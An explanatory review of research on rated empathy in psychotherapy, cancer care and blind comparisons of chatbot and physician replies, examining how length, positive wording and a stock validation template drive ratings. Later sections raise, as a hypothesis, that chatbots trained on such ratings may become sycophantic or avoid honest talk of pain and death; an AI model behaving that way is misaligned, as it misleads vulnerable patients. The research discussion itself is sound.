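Observers' ratings of empathy predict outcomes better in psychotherapy. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). The correlation generally held across types of therapy and problem, although its size varied considerably. Clients' ratings were the best predictor, according to Mad in America, a website that covers psychiatry and psychotherapy.

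*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), the group's previous meta-analysis, gives figures for each kind of rater. It covered 59 samples and 3,599 clients and found an overall correlation of 0.31 between empathy ratings and outcomes. The correlation was 0.32 for clients' ratings and 0.25 for observers' ratings, but the difference was not significant.

| Who rated the empathy | Correlation with outcome in cancer care (Lelorain and colleagues) | Correlation with outcome in psychotherapy (Elliott and colleagues, 2011) |
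|---|---|---|
| Patient or client | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Outside observer | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Clinician | Too few studies for a reliable figure | 0.20 |

The 2011 analysis also covered empathic accuracy, which researchers measure by asking therapists to predict how clients would describe themselves and comparing the predictions with the clients' actual descriptions. It was almost unrelated to outcome (0.08), though only five samples included it.

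Observers may do better in therapy research than in cancer research because their task is different. In the classic method, trained raters listened to two to five minutes of a session and judged whether the therapist's response took away from what the client had expressed, matched it or added to it. To do this, they had to follow the client closely. Coders in the cancer research mostly classified the doctor's remarks by type. The two fields differ in many other ways, including how long clinicians and patients have together, so this explanation is only plausible. Research on one type of remark gives it some support.

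### Counting empathic remarks

An empathic reflection is a remark meant mainly to show a client that the therapist has understood. In one example from the 2011 paper, a client says he is panicking and worries he is falling apart, and the therapist replies that it's "kind of like you don't even know yourself anymore". The technique is widely taught in counselling courses. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) examined whether clients do better when therapists use more empathic reflections, regardless of how well they use them.

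Across 43 samples and 2,710 clients, the average correlation between reflections and effectiveness was about 0.02. Reflections didn't predict what clients did next in the session (−0.01), how clients rated particular moments when they reviewed recordings (0.04), or how they were doing at the end of therapy (0.03). More complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Summaries of several things the client had said (0.15) and reflections of the client's wish to change (0.12) had slightly higher correlations, but neither was significant.

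Reflections may still help clients despite this result. Many of the studies concerned motivational interviewing for substance misuse, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, so the result may not apply to other kinds of counselling. The researchers also entered a result as zero when a study reported only that it was not significant, which pulls the average towards zero. Therapists may also use more reflections with clients who are struggling, which would hide a real benefit.

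Elliott and colleagues think the main problem is that the same kind of remark can succeed or fail. They describe two remarks a therapist made to a client, Paula, each of which a count would record as one reflection. In the first, the therapist made an overambitious guess about her feelings of failure, and Paula sighed, stayed silent for almost nine seconds and then said "no". In a later session, the therapist summed up Paula's effort to stand up for herself without being too aggressive, and she readily agreed.

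They therefore recommend looking at three steps in sequence: the client describes a difficulty, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or rejects that understanding. Lelorain and colleagues similarly recommend looking first at how the patient reacts. Someone who rates the therapist's remark without seeing the client's answer has to guess whether the client accepted it.

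This result is consistent with the much higher correlation for empathy in general, because the measures behind that figure mostly assess the quality of the therapist's understanding. Presence and quality seem quite different. EPITOME falls somewhere between measuring the two, since its coders grade the strength of a reply but don't record whether the recipient agreed.

### Does a good impression inflate the correlations?

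Patients who like their doctor may rate everything about a visit highly, including the doctor's empathy and their own progress. This could create a correlation between empathy and outcome ratings even if empathy had no effect on outcomes. If a general good impression accounted for 23% of the variation in each set of ratings, and nothing else connected them, they would correlate at 0.23, which is the average correlation in cancer care.

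There is good evidence that such impressions affect the ratings. Elliott and colleagues (2011) cite a review of a widely used client questionnaire in which empathy scores correlated 0.62 with scores for the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with those for positive regard. Analyses of those scores typically found one general factor behind them all. Some outcome measures also overlap with empathy. Two of the seven cancer articles on satisfaction used satisfaction questionnaires with items very close to empathy.

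In many studies, the same person rates both the empathy and the outcome. In *Therapist Emotion and Emotional Change With Clients*, for example, 69 clients rated their therapist's empathy and the quality of the session after each session, for a total of 593 sessions. Higher empathy ratings predicted higher session ratings, but the client's mood that day could have influenced both.

Prospective studies reduce the problem, since a passing mood is less likely to affect ratings taken months apart. The low average of 0.07 in the prospective cancer studies therefore counts against the idea that empathy has lasting benefits. But most of those studies compared empathy in one consultation or period with outcomes three or six months later. Much else happens to a cancer patient in that time, and a real benefit that lasted only a week would be gone by then. Separating the ratings in time also doesn't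 remove the effect of stable differences between people, such as a tendency to see both doctors and life favourably.

Outcomes that patients don't report themselves are a better test, because liking a doctor can't directly change a laboratory result. Lelorain and colleagues found no difference between the correlations for patient-reported and objective outcomes. If good impressions fully explained the correlations, those for objective outcomes should have been near zero. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because few of the outcomes were physical and a comparison between small groups can easily miss a real difference.

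The individual studies with objective outcomes have conflicting results. In one that Lelorain and colleagues cite, patients with digestive cancer had fewer surgical complications when their doctors established good rapport and showed care and understanding. In another, the same qualities predicted a higher risk of death after bad-news consultations. The researchers suggest that too much emotional empathy may convey hopelessness. Doctors may also be gentler with patients they can see are dying, in which case the illness would explain the empathy.

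Studies of diabetes conflict as well. Noordman and colleagues cite one in which doctors who rated themselves as more empathic had patients with better blood-sugar control, while the 2019 paper by Bernardo and colleagues cites another that found no relationship between doctors' self-ratings and patients' laboratory results. Patients rated neither empathy nor outcome in these studies, which avoids the shared-rater problem, but the studies don't show whether patients' or observers' ratings predict blood sugar.

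The objection applies less easily to observers' ratings in psychotherapy. Observers don't share the client's feelings about the therapist, yet their ratings correlated 0.25 with outcome, compared with 0.32 for clients' own ratings. Flückiger (2018) reports a similar result for the therapeutic alliance. In more than 300 studies, a stronger alliance was associated with better outcomes regardless of who assessed it or which outcome measure researchers used. However, an observer can hear that a client is doing well and rate the therapist as more empathic because of it.

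Improvement could also cause good ratings. According to an article from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, clients who do better in therapy may simply come to like their therapists more. Random assignment would rule this out, and Noordman and colleagues cite two experiments that used it. In one, an empathic style combined with raising positive expectations left people less anxious after a consultation. In the other, emotionally supportive communication during bad news reduced anxiety and improved people's memory of the medical information. The memory result is especially useful because a good impression can't directly inflate it. Both experiments concern short-term effects, and the first can't separate the effect of empathy from that of positive expectations.

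Shared impressions probably explain a good part of the correlation in cancer care, and could explain most of it. They are a less convincing explanation for psychotherapy, where ratings from people outside the relationship predict outcomes almost as well as clients' ratings do.

### General skill or individual fit

Training a chatbot on many people's ratings pushes it towards replies that people rate highly on average. That would help most if some therapists were better than others at forming relationships with clients in general, and if their clients improved more as a result. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* tested this by separating clients' ratings of the alliance into each therapist's average and each client's difference from that average. Clients who reported a stronger alliance than their therapist's other clients had better outcomes,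 but therapists with higher average ratings were no more likely to have clients who did well.

This could mean that a therapist has to suit the individual client. It could also be the good-impression problem again, because the individual part of the rating includes each client's general tendency to give high or low scores. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, a meta-analysis with 827 correlations, suggests a larger role for the therapist. It found that an index of the therapist's contribution affected how strongly alliance and outcome were related. Both papers concern alliance, which is broader than empathy, so they don't show whether a generally empathic style helps most people.

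### From clinicians to chatbots

How much of this applies to a chatbot depends on why patients' ratings predict outcomes. Lelorain and colleagues suspect that patients call a doctor empathic for being kind, thoughtful and thorough, and consider only two of CARE's ten items to be about empathy. A thorough doctor may also notice a side effect that a hurried one would miss. In that case, a high empathy rating would partly reflect good medical care, and a chatbot could learn to copy the doctor's phrases, such as "that sounds frightening", without getting any better at asking about symptoms.

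The ratings also cover very different amounts of contact. In 47% of the cancer samples, the rating concerned a doctor's empathy in general, not in a specific consultation. Clients in the 2018 psychotherapy analysis had an average of 25 sessions, according to Mad in America. Preference data for chatbots often consist of judgements about single replies.

The lack of a face or voice may matter less, because Flückiger found that the link between alliance and outcome also holds in internet-mediated therapy. But alliance involves collaboration between two people, and this finding doesn't show whether the link holds when a machine replaces the therapist.

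The result about empathic reflections seems more likely to apply to chatbots, at least as a warning. A rater who rewards a chatbot for including a sentence expressing understanding is rewarding something that had virtually no relationship with whether clients improved when human therapists did it. The observers in psychotherapy offer a more encouraging model, since they listened to several minutes of conversation and judged how well the therapist followed the client. Developers could ask raters to judge chatbot conversations the same way, including the user's next message. That would be difficult with ordinary preference pairs, because the user has usually answered only one of the two replies.

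## Blind comparisons of chatbot and clinician replies

The claim that chatbots are more empathic than doctors comes mainly from studies in which raters compare written replies without knowing who wrote them. The best-known one appeared in April 2023, and many later studies use a similar design.

### The forum study

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 randomly drawn exchanges from October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where members of the public post medical questions and moderators verify the credentials of health professionals who reply. Each exchange included a doctor's reply. The researchers entered each question into a new ChatGPT session, running GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

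Three members of a team of five licensed health professionals then read each question with both replies in random order. The researchers had removed phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". The raters chose the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

The raters preferred ChatGPT's reply to the doctor's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Averaged across raters, 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies scored at least 4 for empathy (empathetic or very empathetic), compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The mean empathy scores were 3.65 for ChatGPT and 2.15 for the doctors. ChatGPT's replies also scored higher for quality (4.13 against 3.26) and were about four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52.

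The almost tenfold gap between the two percentages depends partly on the threshold. Few doctors' replies scored 4 or higher, but fewer than half of ChatGPT's did either. With a threshold of 3, the figures are 85.1% for ChatGPT and 19.5% for doctors, a little over a fourfold gap.

In one exchange, someone had hit their head on a metal bar while running and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The doctor listed warning signs, such as vomiting and confusion, and advised going to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list with more explanation and more encouragement to see a professional. The three raters scored the doctor's reply slightly higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all of them preferred ChatGPT's. Preference data from this exchange would mark ChatGPT's reply as better and omit the doctor's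 higher quality score.

### What the forum study left out

The people who had asked the questions did not rate the replies, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that patients may judge empathy differently from health professionals. They also note that they had not validated their rating questions, that the raters were co-authors of the paper, and that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 62% against the longest quarter of doctors' replies, so length may explain part of the result.

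Ayers and colleagues suggested that chatbots could draft messages for clinicians to edit, and called for randomised trials. Public accounts made stronger claims. UC San Diego's headline, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, doesn't mention that the doctors were forum volunteers. By July 2026, Quartz was reporting that people saw the study as proof that AI might be better than therapists at the emotional core of therapy, although nobody in the study received therapy.

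The design also allows only one reply, so a doctor who asks a good question gets no credit for what the answer would have revealed. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reused 65 of the exchanges but left out replies that asked for more information, because they implied that the conversation had continued. This rule would have excluded the short reply to the bereaved sender, which asked about suicide.

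The doctors were also answering strangers anonymously and in their own time, with no medical records, duty of care or responsibility for what happened next. Ruben and colleagues argue that such replies probably don't represent how doctors write to their own patients.

A later study showed that the result wasn't peculiar to the five original raters. The researchers recruited 1,454 analogue patients online and gave each a single reply, so nobody compared ChatGPT's reply with a doctor's side by side. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors' 2.60. The researchers also told participants that either a doctor or a chatbot had written the reply, sometimes falsely. The "doctor" label raised empathy scores by roughly 0.3 points, but ChatGPT's replies scored about a point higher than the doctors' under either label. Both estimates of the gap are smaller than the 1.5 points in the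 original study.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from a drug-advice service at a German university hospital, using 70 queries sent to the service. The service's doctors are formally responsible for their answers, and a senior doctor approves each one before it goes out. All three blinded evaluators preferred the service's answers and rated their information more highly. Almost all the queries came from other doctors and nobody rated empathy, so the study mainly shows how much the results of such comparisons depend on which human replies researchers choose. The evaluators also recognised nearly all of the GPT-3.5 answers as AI-written, which raises a doubt about the blinding.

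### The 2025 meta-analysis

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and clinicians using questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the clinicians. Pooling the 13 studies with data that could be pooled, all involving ChatGPT, gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The researchers calculated that ChatGPT would have a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison.

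The table lists the studies by topic. Positive effects favour the chatbot.

| Questions about | Who rated empathy | Scale | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Laypeople and health professionals | One item, 1–10 | 2.08 |
| General health, in Ayers and colleagues | Health professionals | One item, 1–5 | 1.91 |
| General health, German website | Analogue patients and doctors | One item, 1–5 | 1.44 |
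| Laboratory results | Health professionals | One item, 1–6 | 1.44 |
| Thyroid conditions | Analogue patients and surgeons | One item, 1–5 | 1.42 |
| Mental health | A psychology student and an intern psychologist | One item, 1–5 | 0.97 |
| Breast reconstruction | Medical students | One item, 1–5 | 0.83 |
| Autism | Health professionals | One item, 1–5 | 0.80 |
| Hospital reception | Laypeople and health professionals | One item, 1–5 | 0.79 |
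| Internal medicine messages | Health professionals | Count of replies they found useful for their empathy | 0.48 |
| Lupus | Analogue patients and rheumatologists | One item, 0–10 | 0.23 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Analogue patients | CARE, 10–50 | 0.15 |
| Skin conditions (ChatGPT) | Laypeople and doctors | One item, 1–5 | −0.99 |
| Cancer | Health professionals | Two items, each 1–5 | Not pooled; favoured chatbots |
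| Skin conditions (Med-PaLM 2) | Coders | Count of empathic remarks | Not pooled; favoured clinicians |

None of the raters had asked the questions. Howcroft and colleagues describe these judgements as proxy measures and accept that ratings from the patients receiving care might have differed. They also note that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, that only three reported testing reliability, and that some scales used wording closer to compassion than to empathy. They judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine.

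The only study that used a validated scale, CARE, found the smallest advantage for ChatGPT, whose average score was 1.38 points higher than the neurologists'. A single study can't show that better scales produce smaller gaps, especially as this one used only four questions and CARE was designed for consultations.

The effects vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Even among the nine GPT-4 studies, the reported variation implies that the true effect in a new study would probably lie between about −0.1 and 2.1. The source of the human replies may explain some of this variation. The unweighted average effect is 1.31 for the five pooled studies that used public forums and websites, and 0.62 for the eight that used private messages or clinic conversations. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two of the 15 studies,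 which produced effects of 0.48 and −0.99. These comparisons involve few studies, which also differ in specialty, model and rater, but they are consistent with the suspicion that using forum replies as the comparison overstates chatbots' advantage.

Both exceptions concern dermatology. Reynolds and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's replies with those dermatologists sent to patients through the medical record. Doctors rated the dermatologists as significantly more empathic, and other raters also tended to favor them. Li and colleagues counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in live chats. Dermatologists used more of these overall, although Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, expressed compassion more often. The researchers hadn't told the model to use empathic language, which may have put it at a disadvantage. With only two studies, it's hard to know whether dermatology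 itself matters.

Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text-based AI is unlikely to harm people through a lack of empathy, but their evidence doesn't support this because it consists only of onlookers' ratings. They are more cautious about benefits, saying it remains uncertain whether the difference in rated empathy matters for patients' health.

### A second review with much of the same evidence

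*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled four of them, finding a slightly larger effect of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). This does not independently confirm the 2025 meta-analysis, because six of the ten studies, including three of the four pooled, appear in both.

The two reviews also report different effects for the three studies they share. Howcroft and colleagues calculated effects of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15, which average 0.80, while the 2026 review arrived at about 1.25 for the same three. The 2026 review estimated some missing measures of spread, which may explain the difference. It also describes the tenfold gap in Ayers and colleagues as an odds ratio, but that figure is a ratio of percentages, and the odds ratio would be about 17.

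The fourth pooled study, by Yan and colleagues (2025), compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease and found almost identical empathy scores (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). On excerpts from multi-turn consultations, raters judged ChatGPT less empathic and worse overall. The doctors in this study may have written more empathic replies than the forum volunteers.

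Replies that score higher for empathy aren't always judged more useful. In the autism study by He and colleagues, which the review includes, ChatGPT scored higher for empathy, but evaluators preferred the doctors' replies more often (46.9% against 34.9%) and considered them slightly more useful.

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website and told GPT-4 to answer them as a physician would. According to the 2026 review, 64 patients rated its replies well above the experts' for empathy (4.18 against 2.70). Doctors identified a few of ChatGPT's replies as potentially harmful, but patients rated those replies as highly useful. Patients' approval was therefore a poor safety check, although ChatGPT gave fewer potentially harmful replies than the experts did.

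The review concludes that these tools "positively impact physician-patient communication", but it found no randomised trials, and in most of the studies it covered, the AI never conversed with a patient. The review also didn't use a formal risk-of-bias tool.

### Newer models and doctors asked to show empathy

Newer chatbots still compare well with forum doctors. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) collected 50 recent questions from r/AskDocs, each with the most upvoted reply from a user the forum had tagged as a physician. Four doctors rated those replies alongside answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physician-tagged replies received significantly more negative ratings for empathy and every other quality except the use of references. Cornelisse and colleagues say that these replies are not a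 benchmark of physicians' performance or formal care.

Gemini was also rated significantly better than GPT-5 for empathy. Differences between models can be large. In *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, which included no replies from clinicians, psychiatrists gave high empathy ratings to 54.2% of answers from Gemini 3.0 Pro but only 14.6% of those from GPT-5.2. A result for one chatbot may therefore be weak evidence about another, even one released around the same time.

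Doctors came much closer to matching the chatbot when researchers asked them to write empathically. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, prepared 15 questions that patients or relatives might ask about end-of-life treatment in intensive care. Experienced intensive-care doctors wrote replies with instructions to be clear and empathetic, and GPT-5 received a similar prompt. Fifteen doctors, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside health care then rated the replies without knowing their source.

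The raters who were doctors or nurses gave the doctors' replies and GPT-5's replies the same median empathy score, 3.2 out of 5. The other raters gave the doctors' replies 3.0 and GPT-5's 3.3. That difference was not significant in the main analysis, but a secondary analysis found a small advantage for GPT-5. The doctors' replies were longer, with a median of 336 Japanese characters, compared with 234 for GPT-5's.

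GPT-5 drafts that doctors had revised scored highest, with medians of 4.3 from health professionals and 4.1 from the other raters. Kokita and colleagues caution that the revision itself may explain these scores, because they had no comparison in which one doctor revised another's draft. The study is too small to prove that motivated doctors and chatbots are equally good at writing empathetic replies. Still, it suggests that the forum result reflects who was writing and under what conditions more than a general limit on doctors' empathy.

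### Whole conversations

Patient actors are only pretending to be ill, but they can judge a conversation they took part in. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), actors rated a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, higher than control groups of clinicians for "showing empathy" and listening. Chatbots' advantage in written text can therefore extend to conversations with several turns.

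The gap in empathy ratings between chatbots and clinicians seems to narrow when they speak rather than write. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 15 actors play out 100 medical scenarios over a video link with the chatbot AMIE and with primary care doctors. The actors' empathy ratings for the two did not differ significantly. They preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining conditions but preferred the doctors for building rapport and partnership. The doctors had their cameras off because AMIE had no face, so they couldn't use expressions or gestures to show concern.

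Real patients may also give lower empathy ratings than actors or onlookers do. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE by text before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. They rated its empathy lower than doctors did, and lower than patient actors had in earlier studies. The study had no comparison group that chatted with a clinician, and it excluded people seeking help with their mental health.

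### From a preferred text to a training target

Blind comparisons provide good evidence that readers often find chatbots' written replies more empathic than clinicians', particularly for questions posted on public forums. They don't show whether the people who asked the questions would have felt understood, because other people rated the replies. They also don't show whether anyone fared better, because the researchers didn't follow up to see, for example, whether the person with the head injury went to hospital or worried less.

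Training poses a further difficulty because a reward model usually has to rank replies from the same chatbot, which is a different task from telling a chatbot's reply from a busy doctor's. Raters could separate curt replies from considerate ones well but choose poorly between two considerate ones. In Ayers and colleagues, empathy and quality scores correlated at 0.59 among doctors' replies but only 0.32 among ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's replies varied less in quality, which tends to lower a correlation, but a developer choosing between them would face the same narrow range.

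Raters may also disagree too much for their individual scores to be reliable. In the intensive-care study, only about 28% of the variation in individual empathy scores reflected consistent differences between replies. By the standard formula, averaging three raters would raise that share to about 54%. A developer comparing replies from a single chatbot might get lower figures, because the study's figures include the large gap between revised and unrevised replies, which would then be absent.

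## How length, positive wording and stock phrases affect ratings

In many blind comparisons, the chatbot's replies are longer than the clinicians' and contain more praise and reassurance. Raters may score the chatbot's replies higher because the replies show more understanding, or because people tend to reward long, kind-sounding text whatever it says. A developer needs to know which explanation is right, because a chatbot can learn to add words and kind phrases more easily than to understand someone.

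### Length

Yong and Chua (2024) asked 188 people, 115 of them health care workers, to rate replies to complaints that patients had emailed to a hospital. GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words, and those from the patient relations staff averaged 76. On a ten-point scale, the median empathy score was 8 for GPT-4 and 4 for the staff. Each extra word was associated with a rise of 0.015 to 0.019 points on each of the four qualities rated, including empathy. At that rate, 100 extra words would correspond to a rise of 1.5 to 1.9 points.

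Even if length had no effect, other differences between staff and GPT-4 replies could produce a figure of that size. Suppose every staff reply had 76 words and scored 4, and every GPT-4 reply had 238 words and scored 8. A line fitted to those scores would rise by 0.025 points per word, even though the data would include no long and short replies by the same author to compare.

Comparisons within each group are more informative. Longer staff replies scored higher than shorter ones, but GPT-4's replies scored well whatever their length. Perhaps the staff who wrote more dealt with the complaint more fully, while GPT-4 always covered the main points. GPT-4's scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for longer replies to score higher.

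Another approach is to limit the length of the chatbot's replies. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, took 200 cancer questions from the same Reddit forum that Ayers and colleagues had used, where the doctors' replies averaged 125 words. They told three chatbots to keep to that length. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, averaging 136 and 140 words, but Claude averaged 198. Cancer specialists then rated the replies without knowing who had written them.

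The chatbots still scored higher for empathy than the doctors, who averaged 2.43 out of 5. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.17, GPT-4 averaged 3.28 and Claude averaged 3.62, though Claude's longer responses may have raised its score.

This test matched the average lengths, not the lengths of the two replies to each question. The doctors' word counts varied much more than GPT-4's, so the doctor's reply to many questions was probably still shorter than GPT-4's. Among the doctors' replies, and among Claude's, longer ones tended to score higher for empathy. Chen and colleagues found no such link for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but each model's replies were all about the same length, so an effect of length would be hard to detect.

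In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), the human writers wrote more than most of the chatbots and still scored lower. The study collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The human writers were 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field, and the researchers asked them to write the most empathic reply they could, with no word limit. Three language models had instructions to write 100 to 150 words. A separate group of 500 people rated the 593 replies without knowing who had written them.

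| Study | Writer | Average words | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Chua | Hospital staff | 76 | 4 out of 10 (median) |
| | GPT-4 | 238 | 8 out of 10 (median) |
| Chen and colleagues | Doctors | 125 | 2.43 out of 5 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 out of 5 |
| | GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 out of 5 |
| | Claude | 198 | 3.62 out of 5 |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | People with psychology degrees | 234 | 3.71 out of 5 |
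| | GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 out of 5 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 out of 5 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 166 | 4.20 out of 5 |

Llama and Qwen outscored the human writers even though their replies were about 70 to 90 words shorter, so length can't explain all of the chatbots' advantage. It may explain part of it where the human replies are very short.

### Correlation, matching and cause

Longer replies tend to score higher, but the cause may be something that goes along with length, such as how carefully the writer read the message. In a survey of 1,455 adults about replies to patients' messages, AI drafts scored 0.43 points higher than human ones on whether people felt cared for, according to HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors*. The researchers, quoted in HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell*, noted that the AI drafts tended to be longer and more detailed.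 Because length and detail came together, the survey can't show which one people liked.

A length-matched test compares replies of similar length. If the chatbot still scores higher, something other than length must account for the remaining gap. Length could still affect ratings, because raters could prefer both the chatbot's wording and longer replies.

To measure the causal effect of length on ratings, a researcher needs two versions of the same reply that differ only in length. This is hard because extra words also add content. Adding a paragraph of reassurance to the short reply to the bereaved sender would test length and reassurance together, and adding a question about who is at home with her would test length and curiosity together. It makes more sense to measure the effect of each kind of addition than to look for a single effect of length.

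Some readers may also treat length as a sign of effort. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people receiving support may take a longer message as evidence of concern. That inference is reasonable when the writer is a friend, but not when it is a chatbot, which can write 200 words in seconds.

### What the chatbots' replies contain

Ruben and colleagues also examined the wording of the replies in the 65 forum exchanges they reused. Eleven trained coders rated 13 features of each reply without knowing who had written it. The differences below are in standard deviations.

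| Feature | Difference between chatbot and doctors |
|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.82 lower |
| Personal, attentive response to what the patient wrote | 1.57 higher |
| Collaborative language | 1.56 higher |
| Encourages follow-up | 1.44 higher |
| Clear structure | 1.38 higher |
| Validation or concern | 0.79 higher |
| Praise for seeking help | 0.66 higher |
| Reassurance | 0.44 higher |

ChatGPT's replies contained more praise and reassurance, but these were among the smaller differences. The forum doctors mainly came across as rushed and impersonal. This is some evidence against the suspicion that chatbots get higher ratings by flattering people. But the coders judged how often and how strongly each feature appeared, and a 200-word reply has more room for all of them than a 50-word one.

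Ruben and colleagues then grouped the features and used the groups to predict empathy ratings from members of the public. One group, which included validation, reassurance, attentive listening and praise, predicted higher ratings for both the doctors and the chatbot. Because the analysis combined these features, it can't show whether praise would raise a rating without attentive listening.

The coded features explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings among the doctors' replies, but only 22% among the chatbot's. They are therefore a weaker guide to ratings in training, which compares two replies from the same chatbot.

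### A well-liked template

Gueorguieva and colleagues also studied the order in which empathic phrases appear. They defined ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person wrote, giving advice and asking a question. Three people labelled the phrases in the same 100 replies to check that they agreed, and one of them then labelled the rest. The researchers then treated each reply as a sequence of tactics and searched for patterns that fitted as many of the models' sequences as possible.

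The template they found runs as follows:

1. The reply may open with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that".
2. It paraphrases the person's message and validates their feelings, in either order and sometimes several times.
3. It may add another expression of feeling or some encouragement.
4. It gives advice and information, and ties them back to the person's situation.
5. It alternates between more validation, encouragement or reframing and more advice, for as long as the reply lasts.

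Depending on the model, 83% to 90% of replies fitted the template, which covered 85% to 92% of the sequence of tactics in those replies. Only 40% of the human replies fitted, and the template covered 82% of the sequence in those.

A template fitted to one set of replies may work less well on another, so the researchers also tested theirs on newer models' replies to 1,000 further posts. The models came from the same three families, and a language model labelled the replies. The template fitted 60% to 83% of the replies and covered 81% to 91% of the tactics in them. It fitted only 6% of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts, and 68% of those comments included a personal experience.

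The long reply to the bereaved sender follows the template exactly. It expresses a feeling ("I'm heartbroken for you"), then offers validation, praises her courage and gives advice about a warm drink. The short reply paraphrases her message once and then asks a question, so it doesn't fit the template.

These percentages may make the models' replies sound more alike than they are. The template allows seven of the ten tactics and lets most of them repeat freely, so two replies can fit it and still share little wording. It leaves out questions, personal experiences and offers of help. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, but it can ask questions, and the three original models did so in only about 1% to 11% of their replies. Failing to ask a question when a message hints at suicidal thoughts is a much more serious fault than starting the reply in a predictable way.

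Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template helps explain why people rate the models' replies so highly. However, they compared replies by different writers and did not test the same content with and without the template. The human replies differed from the models' in many other ways, and a few may have come from a chatbot, because the researchers did not strictly check for this.

The ratings also don't measure the effect of repetition. Each rater saw between four and eight replies, whereas a regular user might see hundreds. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern after several conversations, even if they miss it at first. Someone who is comforted by "That sounds incredibly hard" the first time may be irritated by it after several more. Preference data on single replies don't capture that irritation, so a developer who trains on them would have no reason to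 discourage the phrase.

The researchers also worry that a chatbot that responds the same way to every situation must be ignoring some of the differences between them. They think this could lead to sycophancy, since a chatbot that always validates people will also validate those who are wrong. The study didn't measure sycophancy, so this is a hypothesis.

### Positive language in palliative care

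Chatbots may also get high ratings because they sound more positive. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), describes a study in which people living with cancer preferred empathic statements written by AI to those written by palliative care physicians. The study compared how positive or negative the language of the statements was, and identified positive language as a possible reason for the preference.

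The judges in this study had cancer themselves, which makes their preferences more relevant than those of healthy volunteers. A registry entry on Syfrah (2025) describes a similar trial, in which an AI and a palliative care physician each wrote a brief statement about the patient's illness from the same instructions. Giving both writers the same task avoids one weakness of the forum studies, where the doctors were not told to be empathic.

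Even so, this evidence shows only that positive language is a "potential driver" of patients' choices. Statements that differ in sentiment usually also differ in other ways, such as how specific or direct they are. To test this, researchers would need to change only the positive language in a statement and see whether patients' choices changed.

If positive language does raise ratings, training on those ratings could teach a chatbot to avoid negative words and the subjects that require them. This would be a problem in palliative care, where an honest reply often has to mention fear, pain or death. Software that scores sentiment would probably rate "You're so strong, and there is always hope" as more positive than "It sounds as if you're frightened of dying in pain", but the second shows more understanding of a patient who has just admitted to that fear.

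### Caregivers who complained about length

*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed support than the findings above for the idea that people always want more text and more warmth. The participants were 191 people in the United States who were caring for children. GPT-4o answered 40 questions about childhood infections in four styles (brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic), producing 160 replies. Each caregiver judged six replies, for 1,146 evaluations in total, and rated their satisfaction with eight qualities and with the reply overall.

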